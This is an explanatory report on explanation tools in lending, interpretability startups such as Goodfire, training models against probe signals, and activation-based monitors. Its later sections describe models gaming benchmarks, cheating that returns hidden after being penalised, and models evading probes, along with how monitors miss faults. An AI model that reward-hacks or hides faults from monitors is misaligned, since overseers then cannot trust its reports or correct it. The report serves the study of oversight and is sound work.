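The researchers also asked vendors for a set of changes that would get each refused applicant approved within twelve months, although US law does not require this. They told the vendors which inputs could change within a year, in which direction, and typically by how much. Some vendors took the inputs with the highest SHAP values and changed them by trial and error. One looked for a group of approved applicants whose files the refused applicant could most easily come to resemble. Others used search algorithms.

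On average, the proposed changes got 80 per cent of applicants approved by the logistic regression, with about eight changes each. The averages were 36 per cent with 62 changes for XGBoost, and 27 per cent with 137 changes for the larger neural network. The most successful tool on the neural network got 73 per cent approved, but it needed 538 changes per applicant. Many of those would be the same behaviour recorded in several ways by the credit bureau, but no lender could print them all on a letter. Many of the proposed changes, including 43 per cent of those for the neural network, were also bigger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

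For about a third of applicants, a vendor's advice had nothing in common with the reasons the same vendor had given for the refusal. Advice from two vendors to the same applicant matched even less often. On the XGBoost model, it had no overlap in 88 per cent of cases.

Advice to applicants is harder to get right than the reasons because it depends on cause and effect outside the model. An applicant told to reduce her card balances might do it by taking out a personal loan, which improves one input and worsens another. A vendor can't tell from the credit data which applicants will do that. Blattner and colleagues conclude that no tool can get the necessary causal knowledge from such data alone. They caution against reading their results as an argument against complex models.

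Lenders meet a similar problem when they use explanations to repair a model. If a model refuses minority applicants more often, a lender might use a tool to find which inputs cause the gap and then remove them. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) tested this in a workshop paper from the same project. Two of the proposals they received dropped the inputs that tools had flagged. This did not make the models meaningfully fairer, and it often made them much less accurate. Software that searched automatically through many alternative models did better. A tool may correctly identify what drives a gap and still be a poor guide to closing it, perhaps because the remaining inputs carry much the same information as the dropped ones.

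### What a buyer could learn from the study

Because nobody knew the true reasons, the researchers could rank the tools against each other and against random inputs, but they couldn't say that any tool was right. Their models had also been through much less testing and revision than the ones lenders use. The credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs, so vendors couldn't fully apply their knowledge of lending, and nobody could test the last step, in which a lender turns an input such as a 24-month change in card balances into a phrase on a notice. Few of the vendors did that step for clients, but a tool that passed every test in the study could still have contributed to a misleading notice.

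The researchers masked the vendors' names and changed the labels from one part of the report to the next, so a reader can't follow one company through the tests. They probably had to do this to get competitors to take part, and it let them publish poor results without vendors objecting. But a bank choosing a supplier in 2023 could read that two of five vendors had submitted weaker reasons and had no way to find out which two.

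The bank could, however, run the neighbour test and the test of improving inputs itself, using only its own model, a file of past applicants and the reasons the tool produces. The researchers offer both tests as a method for lenders and regulators to reuse. Even the CFPB's 2022 circular had not included a way for lenders to check an explanation.

Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures, an investor in financial startups, paid for the work. JPMorgan issues credit cards, so it would gain if regulators accepted that lenders can explain complex models. Blattner and colleagues also thank Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, for comments on a report in which SHAP came out best. The report contains plenty that a card issuer or vendor would not like, which counts in its favour. It also gives the raw figures, so readers can disagree with its conclusions,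 as with the shared reasons above.

### Earlier warnings from researchers

Academic researchers had raised most of these problems separately. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues described the "disagreement problem", in which popular attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently and data scientists have no settled way to choose between them. FinRegLab found the same problem with commercial tools and credit data, but also found that some of the disagreement arises because some tools are worse than others.

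Explanations can also be made to deceive. In 2019, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can build it so that LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking reasons for decisions that depend on race. In the same year, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a simple, fair-looking model can serve as the explanation of an unfair one, which they called fairwashing. These were research demonstrations, not evidence that any lender has done this. They matter to a bank examiner because the bank supplies both the model and the explanation, so a dishonest bank could hand over charts that look the same as an honest bank's.

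In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions, such as whether raising an input a little would raise or lower the output. For example, suppose the average applicant has opened two accounts recently and scores 5 for risk, while our applicant has opened six and scores 9. If nothing else differs, SHAP attributes the 4 extra points to the accounts. It gives the same answer whether risk rises by a point with each account or rises to 10 at five accounts and falls back to 9 at six, because it uses only the scores at two and at six. With one fewer new account, our applicant would look less risky in the first model but riskier in the second.

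SHAP is still useful to lenders despite the proof. Adverse action notices state what counted against the applicant, and SHAP can identify that once the lender has chosen a comparison group. But the notice can mislead applicants who read it as advice, as most presumably do. To see how the model's prediction would change if an applicant closed an account, a lender can change that input and run the model again, which takes little compute and needs no attribution method. The result doesn't show what else the applicant would do.

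### Should lenders use models that need no explaining?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use models they can understand. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputed that opaque models are more accurate on data in rows and columns, the kind lenders use.

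One argument for opaque models is that they often predict better, which lets lenders approve people whom a cruder model would refuse. The FinRegLab study has some evidence on accuracy, which it measured by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. XGBoost scored 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, a large gap for a lender.

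But a lender could build a better readable model than the logistic regression. One vendor submitted a model with only 20 inputs, built with a method it had designed to be more transparent. Another constrained XGBoost so that, for nearly all inputs, predicted risk could move in only one direction as the input rose. The report does not show which score belongs to which model, but the weakest of the six vendor-built models scored 0.844 and the other five scored at least 0.863, so at least one of these two came within 0.01 of the best model in the study. Lenders may therefore lose little predictive performance by using a readable model.

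The one-direction rule also deals with the example of the recently opened accounts. If predicted risk can never fall as accounts increase, the second model is impossible, and closing an account can't raise an applicant's predicted risk. The rule doesn't make a model readable as a scorecard is. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* places constrained models of this type among those that only technical specialists can follow, and the people who read a notice are not specialists. But the rule does make the reasons safer to act on, and it seems a better use of a lender's money than a more elaborate attribution tool.

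A readable model would not settle every dispute about reasons, though. Even with the model at the start of this section, which has only two inputs and one addition, the same refusal has two different leading reasons depending on the comparison group. The CFPB could fix that by picking one group for all lenders, at little cost to them.

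## What do the interpretability startups funded since 2024 sell, and to whom?

Interpretability startups sell tools for steering and editing neural networks, monitors for deployed models, training methods, and research that extracts scientific findings from models. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that has raised $207 million, offers all of these, but few of the organisations it names are clearly paying customers. Its most disputed method trains a model on signals from probes. Some AI safety researchers fear that this will make the signals useless for checking the model afterwards.

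### Goodfire: from a public tool to seven-figure contracts

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Ho and Balsam had built a recruiting startup called RippleMatch, and McGrath had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) gives that purpose as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems.

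| Firm | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodfire | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons |
| Goodfire | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| Goodfire | February 2026 | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt |
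| Guide Labs | Undated announcement | $9.3 million | Initialized Capital | Y Combinator, Tectonic Ventures |
| Resect AI | September 2026 | $25 million | Not named | Unnamed private equity investors |

Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 round. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced Goodfire's 2026 round, doesn't list Anthropic as an investor, but the list ends with "and others", so it may be incomplete.

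Goodfire released its first widely available product, Ember, in December 2024. Developers could use two of Meta's open Llama models on Goodfire's servers and turn the features found by a sparse autoencoder up or down. Finding the right features in a large model is slow, so Ember had an automatic mode in which developers described the behaviour they wanted and the software chose the features and their strengths. Goodfire also showed how the software could detect a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, from the model's activations and then turn up the feature for refusing.

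Another demonstration used features to classify financial news as good or bad. The classifier was a small decision tree, and its appeal was that a person could read all of it. It used three features, which Goodfire had labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75 per cent of the time. Goodfire's announcement gives no accuracy for an ordinary classifier on the same texts, so it is hard to know whether 75 per cent is good.

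Like probes, Ember was no use to customers who rented a closed model from its developer.

By early 2026 Goodfire was selling something closer to consultancy. In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam said that the company works with organisations that have their own models or want to adapt an open one, and that its deals start in the seven figures. He named life sciences, financial services, government and other large enterprises as the markets. The service can include guardrails that run while the model is in use and changes to the model itself, though he said Goodfire still relies largely on traditional training techniques to make those changes. Some of what these customers pay for is therefore ordinary machine-learning engineering by people who also know interpretability.

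Goodfire has since packaged its methods as a product again. Developments Today's *Mechanistic interpretability is moving from research idea toward product category*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a tool called Silico that lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training. Goodfire calls it the first off-the-shelf tool to cover model building from assembling the data to training. AI agents do much of the work that used to need a specialist. If that works, customers could need fewer of Goodfire's expensive staff, and the company could sell to many more firms. The article names no customers and gives no prices.

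### Guide Labs and Resect AI

Guide Labs follows Cynthia Rudin's advice to use models that people can understand, and applies it to language models. Its founders argue that models trained only to predict the next word tend to give explanations unrelated to how they reached their outputs. They have built a language model with about a billion parameters that gives, with each output, the factors behind it, the parts of the prompt it drew on, and the training data that influenced it most.

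One of the intended users is a loan officer who wants to check whether a language model is relying on race or sex. If the design forces every output to pass through the listed factors, the explanation can't leave out part of the computation. Such omissions are the main weakness of the attribution tools sold to lenders. The names of the factors could still mislead the loan officer. The model is also small compared with the larger of the two on Ember, which had 70 billion parameters. Guide Labs says its constraints don't reduce performance, but it published no figures with the announcement. It was inviting selected organisations to test the model and named no customers.

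Resect AI, a company of about 30 people based in Washougal, Washington, claims to stop a language model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, before they happen. GeekWire reports that the company's patented technology reads and changes the model's internal state while the model generates text, and produces an audit trail for compliance staff. The company targets publishing, finance, healthcare, research and education.

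Outsiders can't yet check much of this. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026), the company planned to offer open-source tools through an online code repository, which was empty at launch. It had published two fact-checking models built on the open model Qwen3. The smaller one averaged 72.3 per cent on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for judging whether a document supports a claim, and SiliconANGLE reports this as a 7.4 per cent improvement on Qwen3. These models check finished claims, so the score isn't evidence for the product Resect raised the money to sell, which is software that changes another model's internals while that model is generating text.

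### Who pays, and for what

None of Goodfire's three funding announcements gives revenue. The organisations it names can at least be sorted by what they wanted.

| Purpose | Named organisations | What they did with Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering and editing | Rakuten, Apollo Research, Haize Labs | Early users of Ember, whom Goodfire calls partners |
| Monitoring | Rakuten | Put probes into use to detect personal data (October 2025) |
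| Training | None | Goodfire was recruiting a few "design partners" in February 2026 |
| Scientific discovery | Prima Mente, Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Radical AI | Studied scientific models; Goodfire calls them partners or collaborators |

Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, most resembles the explainable-AI vendors' former customers, which were large firms with a compliance problem and a model in daily use. Apollo Research and Haize Labs are specialists that test AI systems for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Goodfire also names Microsoft as a partner but doesn't state the partnership's purpose.

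Prima Mente, a health startup, is the only organisation on the list that has been publicly described as a customer. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls it one of Goodfire's first customers, while Goodfire groups it with its partners. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, spoke of a couple of significant revenue projects for big companies without naming the companies. Rakuten and Mayo Clinic may well pay Goodfire, but Goodfire hasn't said so in its announcements.

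Goodfire's work with Prima Mente shows why scientific discovery is an attractive line of business. Prima Mente had a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire's researchers examined it and concluded that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the scientific literature had not described as a sign of the disease. The research organisation Arc Institute used Goodfire's tools in a similar way on its DNA model, Evo 2, and Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu credits them with extracting new biological concepts. Radical AI, which works on materials, has partnered with Goodfire since July 2025.

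A customer who uses interpretability for scientific discovery can check the explanation independently. A laboratory can measure fragment length in new patients to see whether it really signals Alzheimer's, without the model or Goodfire. A refused borrower reading a notice, or a risk committee reading a chart, usually has no other way to check the explanation. Goodfire's claim to have found a new class of biomarkers will need this kind of test before a doctor can use it.

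Training gets the most space in Goodfire's plans but has no named customer. When critics questioned those plans in February 2026, one researcher who had talked to the company replied that training wasn't its main plan, and that the clients it had discussed publicly came to it for scientific work and sparse autoencoders.

### Intentional design

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath describes how developers now train a model, test it, change the data and train again, without seeing what the model is learning along the way. He wants to use interpretability to see what each training example would teach the model, and then choose what it learns. He calls this intentional design.

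His example is a set of arithmetic solutions written in pirate slang. A model trained on them gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model so that it predicts the example better. Goodfire compares that direction with the directions of the features in a sparse autoencoder:

aᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(t) × ⟨dᵢ, g(t)⟩

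T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, fᵢ(t) is how active feature i is at token t, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and g(t) is the change in activations that training favours at that token. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. Suppose a tiny network stores arithmetic in the direction [1, 0, 0] and pirate slang in [0, 1, 0], both features have an activity of 1, and training favours the change [0.2, 0.6, 0.1]. The scores are 0.2 for arithmetic and 0.6 for pirate slang, so training on this example would push the network three times as strongly toward slang as toward arithmetic.

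A language model can then use the feature labels to select which lessons to keep, following instructions such as "stop talking like a pirate". These labels are often unreliable.

Removing the slang is harder. McGrath says that deleting that part of the gradient fails, because the examples still reward slang and the network finds another way to learn it. His rule is to change what training rewards rather than fight the process. One published technique that follows this rule is inoculation prompting. If developers know that a model can win a training task by cheating, they tell it beforehand that cheating is allowed, so that when it cheats it doesn't also learn to ignore instructions.

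McGrath says Goodfire has algorithms for choosing among the lessons in an example, but the essay doesn't describe them. On the podcast he gave commercial reasons for leaving them out, and added that if a method turned out to be dangerous, the company would not want to have already published all but the last step.

### Where the 58 per cent comes from

The first published demonstration is simpler than the pirate example and doesn't sort gradients at all. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to score a model's corrections of its own mistakes, and trained the model to get higher scores. The seven researchers all work at Goodfire. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and went through five steps:

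1. Gemma answered questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the claims that could be checked and looked them up on the web.
2. The researchers used Gemini's verdicts to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the chance that it is false.
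3. When a claim looked false, the software opened a separate conversation and asked Gemma to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Two more probes scored the result, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. They had learned from Gemini's verdicts on earlier attempts. The untrained Gemma also judged whether the text was readable and on topic, and the software multiplied the scores together.
5. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores, ran for 360 steps.

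Suppose Gemma writes that a chemist was born in 1871, and the second probe estimates an 80 per cent chance that this is false. Gemma is asked to reconsider and changes the year to 1867. If the correction probe scores the change at 0.9 and the other two scores are 1, the reward is 0.9. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers adjusted the reward to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 withdrawals.

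The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the student model's text, so the student could earn a better score only by writing different text.

The researchers tested the result with the monitor on. For each claim the monitor flagged, the model wrote 32 possible responses, the probes chose one, and the software inserted it into the answer before the model continued. Hallucinations fell by 58 per cent on 999 questions kept out of training.

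| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations |
| --- | --- |
| Trained model, with no monitor | 10% |
| Trained model with monitor, corrections kept out of the answer | 31% |
| Untrained model with monitor, corrections inserted in the answer | About the same 31% |
| Trained model with monitor, corrections inserted, best of 32 | 58% |

In its funding announcement, Goodfire says it "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". Prasad and colleagues openly report the details, and their abstract states that the 58 per cent reduction applies only with the probes running. The announcement omits this condition, so a customer might think that the trained model alone hallucinates half as much. On its own, it hallucinated 10 per cent less. Correcting or withdrawing flagged claims added 13 points. Putting those corrections into the answer added another 35, because they stopped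 the model from building on its own mistakes and seem to have made it more careful. An untrained model with the probe-based monitor achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent, so roughly half of the headline figure was available without reward training.

The monitor also missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model still produced. Of the 56 the monitor caught, the model corrected about 12, withdrew about 20 and handled about 24 badly. About one in seven of the monitor's flags was on a claim that wasn't a hallucination.

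Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and judged the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to get some kind of claim wrong, the probes will have learned that error and the test will have scored it as correct. The researchers checked samples by hand, which helps, but an independent judge would have made the result much stronger. They also tested only one model on one fault.

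They checked for ways the improvement might be misleading. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Inserting corrections lowered the count to 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. In rare cases, repeated corrections made an answer incoherent.

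Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest fall was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the researchers' tests may have missed damage to the model, since they also missed much of what it could do. Without the added training, Gemma scored 23.3 in their tests on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 83.8.

The main reason to buy is cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score the first 300 steps of training would have cost $344,064, and they spent $3,818 on the probes instead. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, gives a conflicting figure of about $2,500 for all 360 steps, but both figures are a small fraction of the Gemini estimate. The saving appears to leave out the one-off cost of getting Gemini's labels for the probes, which matters less the longer the training runs.

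The probes also did better than the simpler alternative of asking Gemma to rate its own corrections out of ten. With 256 candidates to choose from, choosing by probe gave results nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing by Gemma's ratings. This is probably the most useful finding for the interpretability business in general, because it suggests that a model's activations contain information about errors that the model doesn't report when asked. Goodfire guesses that the model may treat a factual question a little like a request for fiction, or that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers.

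### Does training on a signal ruin it?

Critics object to the principle of training on a signal that people use for oversight, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls "the most forbidden technique". As with the cat probe in the first section, the model may keep a fault in a form that the monitor no longer detects. The overseer is then worse off, because her monitor shows no fault in a model that still has one. Labenz gave an example from OpenAI, whose researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning included plans to cheat. Cheating fell at first but later returned without the written plans.

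Satya Benson raised the question in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Benson wrote that choosing among the lessons in a gradient seemed different in structure from penalising bad thoughts, but didn't know whether the difference was enough. One reply argued that it would be enough only if Goodfire could correctly interpret every component of the gradient. Since nobody can, the pressure would move to the parts nobody understands.

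Another objection is that a developer who trains a model with interpretability tools can no longer use them as an independent check on it, even if the training method works well. Accountants warn against this kind of self-review. Anthropic's Amodei has proposed using interpretability as a test set, to check a finished model with a method that played no part in its training.

In response to the first objection, Goodfire says it looked for the failure and didn't find it. McGrath writes that the method kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. In a comparison based on a single training run, the scoring probes chose corrections just as well when the researchers ran them on the trained model instead of the frozen copy. McGrath said that in this case it was easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

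The evidence is real but limited. Prasad and colleagues point out that the probes that detect hallucinations were never part of the reward. Training rewarded good corrections, while the critics worry about training that punishes a detected fault. The hallucination monitor still worked after training, but this is only weak evidence about the critics' case. The relevant evidence comes from the scoring probes. McGrath also said that with enough training the model became incoherent, and the researchers stopped there. Nobody knows what would have happened to the probes in a longer run on a model that stayed coherent, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result.

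They could also check their work, because Gemini with web search can find out whether a chemist was born in 1867, and they would have noticed if a probe had stopped tracking the truth. There is no such check for whether a model is trying to deceive its users, which is the fault safety researchers most want monitors for. Balsam accepts the distinction. He said he would not recommend using these techniques now to make a model less deceptive, and that there may be faults on which nobody should ever use them.

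Researchers at FAR AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published a broader test within days of Goodfire's paper. According to McGrath and Balsam, some of its set-ups produced models that evaded the probe and others did not, and the probe's accuracy made a large difference. If so, both sides are right about some cases, and a customer needs to know which case applies to her before she trains a model.

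On the second objection, McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. Training methods have to use little compute because they run constantly, but a developer tests a finished model only once before release, so the testing methods can be slow and thorough. He concedes that this is hypothetical, and that the most successful tools all share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent a second set can be. Keeping the two sets separate would also take some discipline, because a developer that fails the final test will want to know why and retrain, and after a few rounds the test has become part of the training.

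Several people outside the company think the research is worth doing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took that position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. McGrath's essay thanks Nanda for comments on the draft. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that a probe only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. The commenter was more worried by methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because they might produce models that no probe can read. After training against a fixed probe, as in *Features as Rewards*, the commenter thought a developer could probably train a new one.

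*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* is more cautious, accepting that the straightforward version is a bad idea for language models. But it argues that the human brain does something somewhat similar. The brain rewards us for merely believing that a faraway friend is happy, so some of its rewards depend on internal states, yet people usually remain compassionate.

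Goodfire sells monitors as well as training, so it has a commercial reason to be careful that its training doesn't make models harder to monitor. "If we destroyed monitorability, we would destroy one of our value propositions," Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution. But customers may not be able to tell when this has happened, because a monitor that has stopped working raises fewer alarms, and they may well take that for an improvement.

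For now, Goodfire's founders say that nobody should use intentional design on frontier (the most advanced) models. When Goodfire did all the work itself, it could enforce that advice. A tool such as Silico leaves more of the decision to the customer, and a customer with a deadline may be less willing to wait.

McGrath has said he would first want evidence from a serious auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. If auditors found planted faults as often in models trained with Goodfire's methods as in other models, the critics would have much less to object to.

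## How well do monitors that read a model's internals work?

Probes catch most of the behaviour they are trained to find, and they cost far less than having a second language model read everything. But if only one session in a thousand is bad, nearly all the flags from a probe with good test results will be false alarms, so the customer depends on whatever checks follow the probe. Almost all the public figures come from vendors and model developers testing their own monitors.

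### From activations to an alarm

The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training fits w and b to texts that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless. For example, a probe on a toy network of three neurons might have weights [3, −2, 1] and a constant of −2. It would give a token with activations [0.9, 0.1, 0.4] a score of 0.71, and one with activations [0.2, 0.7, 0.3] a score of 0.08.

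A session can run to thousands of tokens, so a monitor that scores each token needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a toxicologist asks a 20-token question in which the name of a poison scores 0.97 and every other token scores 0.05. A monitor that takes the highest score flags her, while one that takes the average, about 0.10, doesn't. But averaging fails on long sessions. If 20 tokens in a row score 0.97 in a session of 10,000 and the rest score 0.05, the average is about 0.05. One compromise is to average every run of 20 tokens and take the highest of those averages, which gives 0.10 for the toxicologist and 0.97 for the long session.

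Both kinds of error happen in practice. Probes that score text as it streams often react to technical vocabulary, so they flag biologists and chemists doing ordinary work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, finds that probes built for short inputs do badly on long ones.

The vendor or the customer then sets a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad sessions but also flags more harmless ones, so a probe's detection and false-positive rates apply only to the threshold at which they were measured. Sessions that score above the threshold go to a slower check, usually by a language model that reads the text, and sometimes then to a person.

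This arrangement saves money because the slow check reads only a small share of the traffic. According to the Gemini paper, having a similarly capable model read every exchange could double the cost of running a service. If a model uses 30 billion of its parameters for each token, it does at least 30 billion multiplications per token. A probe that reads 7,000 activations does 7,000 multiplications, about four million times fewer.

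Getting the activations takes more work than doing the probe's arithmetic. At two bytes each, 7,000 activations per token take up 14 kilobytes, so copying them out for a million tokens would mean moving 14 gigabytes. It makes more sense to run the probe on the machines that run the model, but engineers have tuned those machines for speed, not for reading activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* adds that the largest models are harder to work with than the small models researchers usually study, because they have more complicated architectures and reason over many steps.

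### Goodfire's monitor on Baseten

Baseten runs AI models on its own servers for other firms, so it can run probes on them. In October 2026 Goodfire launched a monitor on Baseten, with test results for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Press summaries first said the monitor caught 94 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7 per cent of harmless ones. Later summaries gave 93 per cent and 5.5 per cent, with a cost of about $185 per million exchanges.

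The two sets of figures could come from the same probe at different thresholds, since raising the threshold lowers both the share of bad sessions caught and the rate of false flags. A retrained probe or a different test set could also explain the difference. The drop from 94% to 93% may be chance, because in a test with 100 bad sessions it would be one session. The fall in false flags matters more to a customer, who would see about 32,000 fewer of them in every million sessions.

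Before relying on either set, a customer should ask Goodfire who decided which sessions were bad. If a language model labelled both the training examples and the test sessions, the test has the same weakness as Goodfire's work on reducing hallucinations, where Gemini labelled both.

The customer should also ask whether 5.5 per cent is the false-flag rate of the probe alone or of the whole pipeline. The price of $185 per million exchanges, about a fiftieth of a cent each, is far more than a simple probe's arithmetic would cost, so it may include a language model that reads the flagged exchanges. If that model read 5.5 per cent of exchanges at a fifth of a cent each, it would account for $110 of the $185. Engineering and profit could explain the price equally well. But if the price does include a second check, the accuracy figures may include it too, and then no further stage would remove the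 remaining false flags.

The accuracy figures are per session, but the price is per exchange. An agent's session might contain 50 exchanges, so monitoring a million sessions would cost about $9,250. The effect on accuracy is larger. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless exchanges will flag about 39 per cent of harmless 50-exchange sessions at least once, if the errors are independent.

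### One bad session in a thousand

If a customer runs a million sessions through the monitor and 1,000 are bad, a 93 per cent detection rate means it catches 930 and misses 70. With a 5.5 per cent false positive rate, it also flags 54,945 of the 999,000 harmless sessions. About 1.7 per cent of its 55,875 flags are correct.

The same monitor looks much better where bad sessions are common.

| Share of sessions that are bad | Bad sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
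| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 14.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94.4% |

The bottom row is realistic for some test sets. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models, including Kimi K3, gamed the measure of success instead of doing the task in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts on three common benchmarks for agents. A vendor who tested a monitor for this behaviour on sessions like these could truthfully say that nearly all its flags were right. A bank that used the same monitor on its customer-service chatbot would find that a much smaller share were right.

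Reviewing all 55,875 flags at five minutes each would take one person about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Automatically blocking flagged sessions would turn away one harmless user in eighteen. The customer therefore needs a very accurate second check. If that check keeps 95 per cent of the bad sessions that the probe caught, it will flag 884 bad sessions. For half of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag only 884 of the 54,945 harmless sessions, or 1.6 per cent. For nine in ten to be right, it can wrongly flag only one in 560.

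Repeating the check at the same quality helps less than one might expect. If the second check also caught 93 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of harmless ones, 22 per cent of the final flags would be right. The real share would probably be lower, because that figure assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A harmless session that the probe wrongly flags is likely to look suspicious to a language model as well. A discussion of poisons between two toxicologists, for example, resembles a harmful conversation in both its words and its activations.

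Snowflake, the data company that bought TruEra, has published a real case. Its detector reads the records of what AI agents did, not their activations, so it is evidence about false alarms in general and not about probes. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a review of 610 flagged sessions from inside the company:

- 21 were confirmed detections, or 3.4 per cent.
- 2 were possible detections.
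- 26 needed more context.
- 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that the detector's confidence was a poor substitute for context. An activation monitor would have the same problem, because an agent that tests a network for weaknesses may do the same thing whether or not somebody has approved the test. The approval may be in an email the model never processed. A useful second check therefore needs information from outside the session, which a more accurate probe would not provide.

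The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many bad sessions the detector missed. Every customer has this problem, because checking the flags reveals which ones are false, but misses stay hidden until they cause harm.

### Finding personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's best-documented commercial deployment is the monitor at Rakuten, which it announced in October 2025. The monitor looks for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers, so that Rakuten can avoid passing private data to outside service providers.

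Personal data is a favourable case for a monitor. Rakuten can set a low threshold because wrongly hiding an ordinary word does little harm, while missing a customer's phone number may let it reach another company. People also know what personal data looks like, and can check most flags by reading the text.

According to the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire could not train the monitor on real customers' personal data, so it used synthetic examples, but the monitor had to work on real messages. Synthetic messages tend to be tidier. One might give a phone number in the standard format, where a real customer leaves out the area code or splits the number between two messages. A high score on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works on real messages, and Rakuten would need to test it on real messages labelled by people with permission to read them.

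The monitor also had to work in English and Japanese, and to mark individual tokens instead of whole messages. Tokens don't always match words. Japanese is usually written without spaces, so one token may contain the end of a name and the start of the next word. If the monitor skips the last token of a phone number, the message may be sent with four digits visible. A score that counts the message as caught would not reflect this error.

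The usual alternative to a probe is to have a language model read each message and judge whether it contains personal data. The advantages Latent Space gives for probes all concern price and speed. Personal data is visible in the text, so a capable language model could find it too. A customer comparing the two should ask for results from both on the same real messages. The comparison depends heavily on which language model the vendor chooses as the judge, because a probe can easily outperform a small, cheap one.

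### Raw activations or sparse autoencoder features?

Goodfire called the Rakuten monitor a sparse autoencoder probe, meaning that it reads features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the model's own activations. The appeal is that a person can inspect what the probe relies on. If a detector of personal data depends on a feature labelled "digits in groups", an engineer can guess that it will miss names.

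Latent Space reports that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat those trained on sparse autoencoder features, and lists personal data, hallucination and harmful intent among the tasks. This is probably because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and a probe that reads only its features can't use whatever the autoencoder left out. For example, if a toy network's activations are [0.9, 0.1, 0.4], the features might rebuild them as [0.9, 0, 0.4]. If harmful intent shows up mainly in the second neuron, a probe on the raw activations can find it, but a probe on the features can't.

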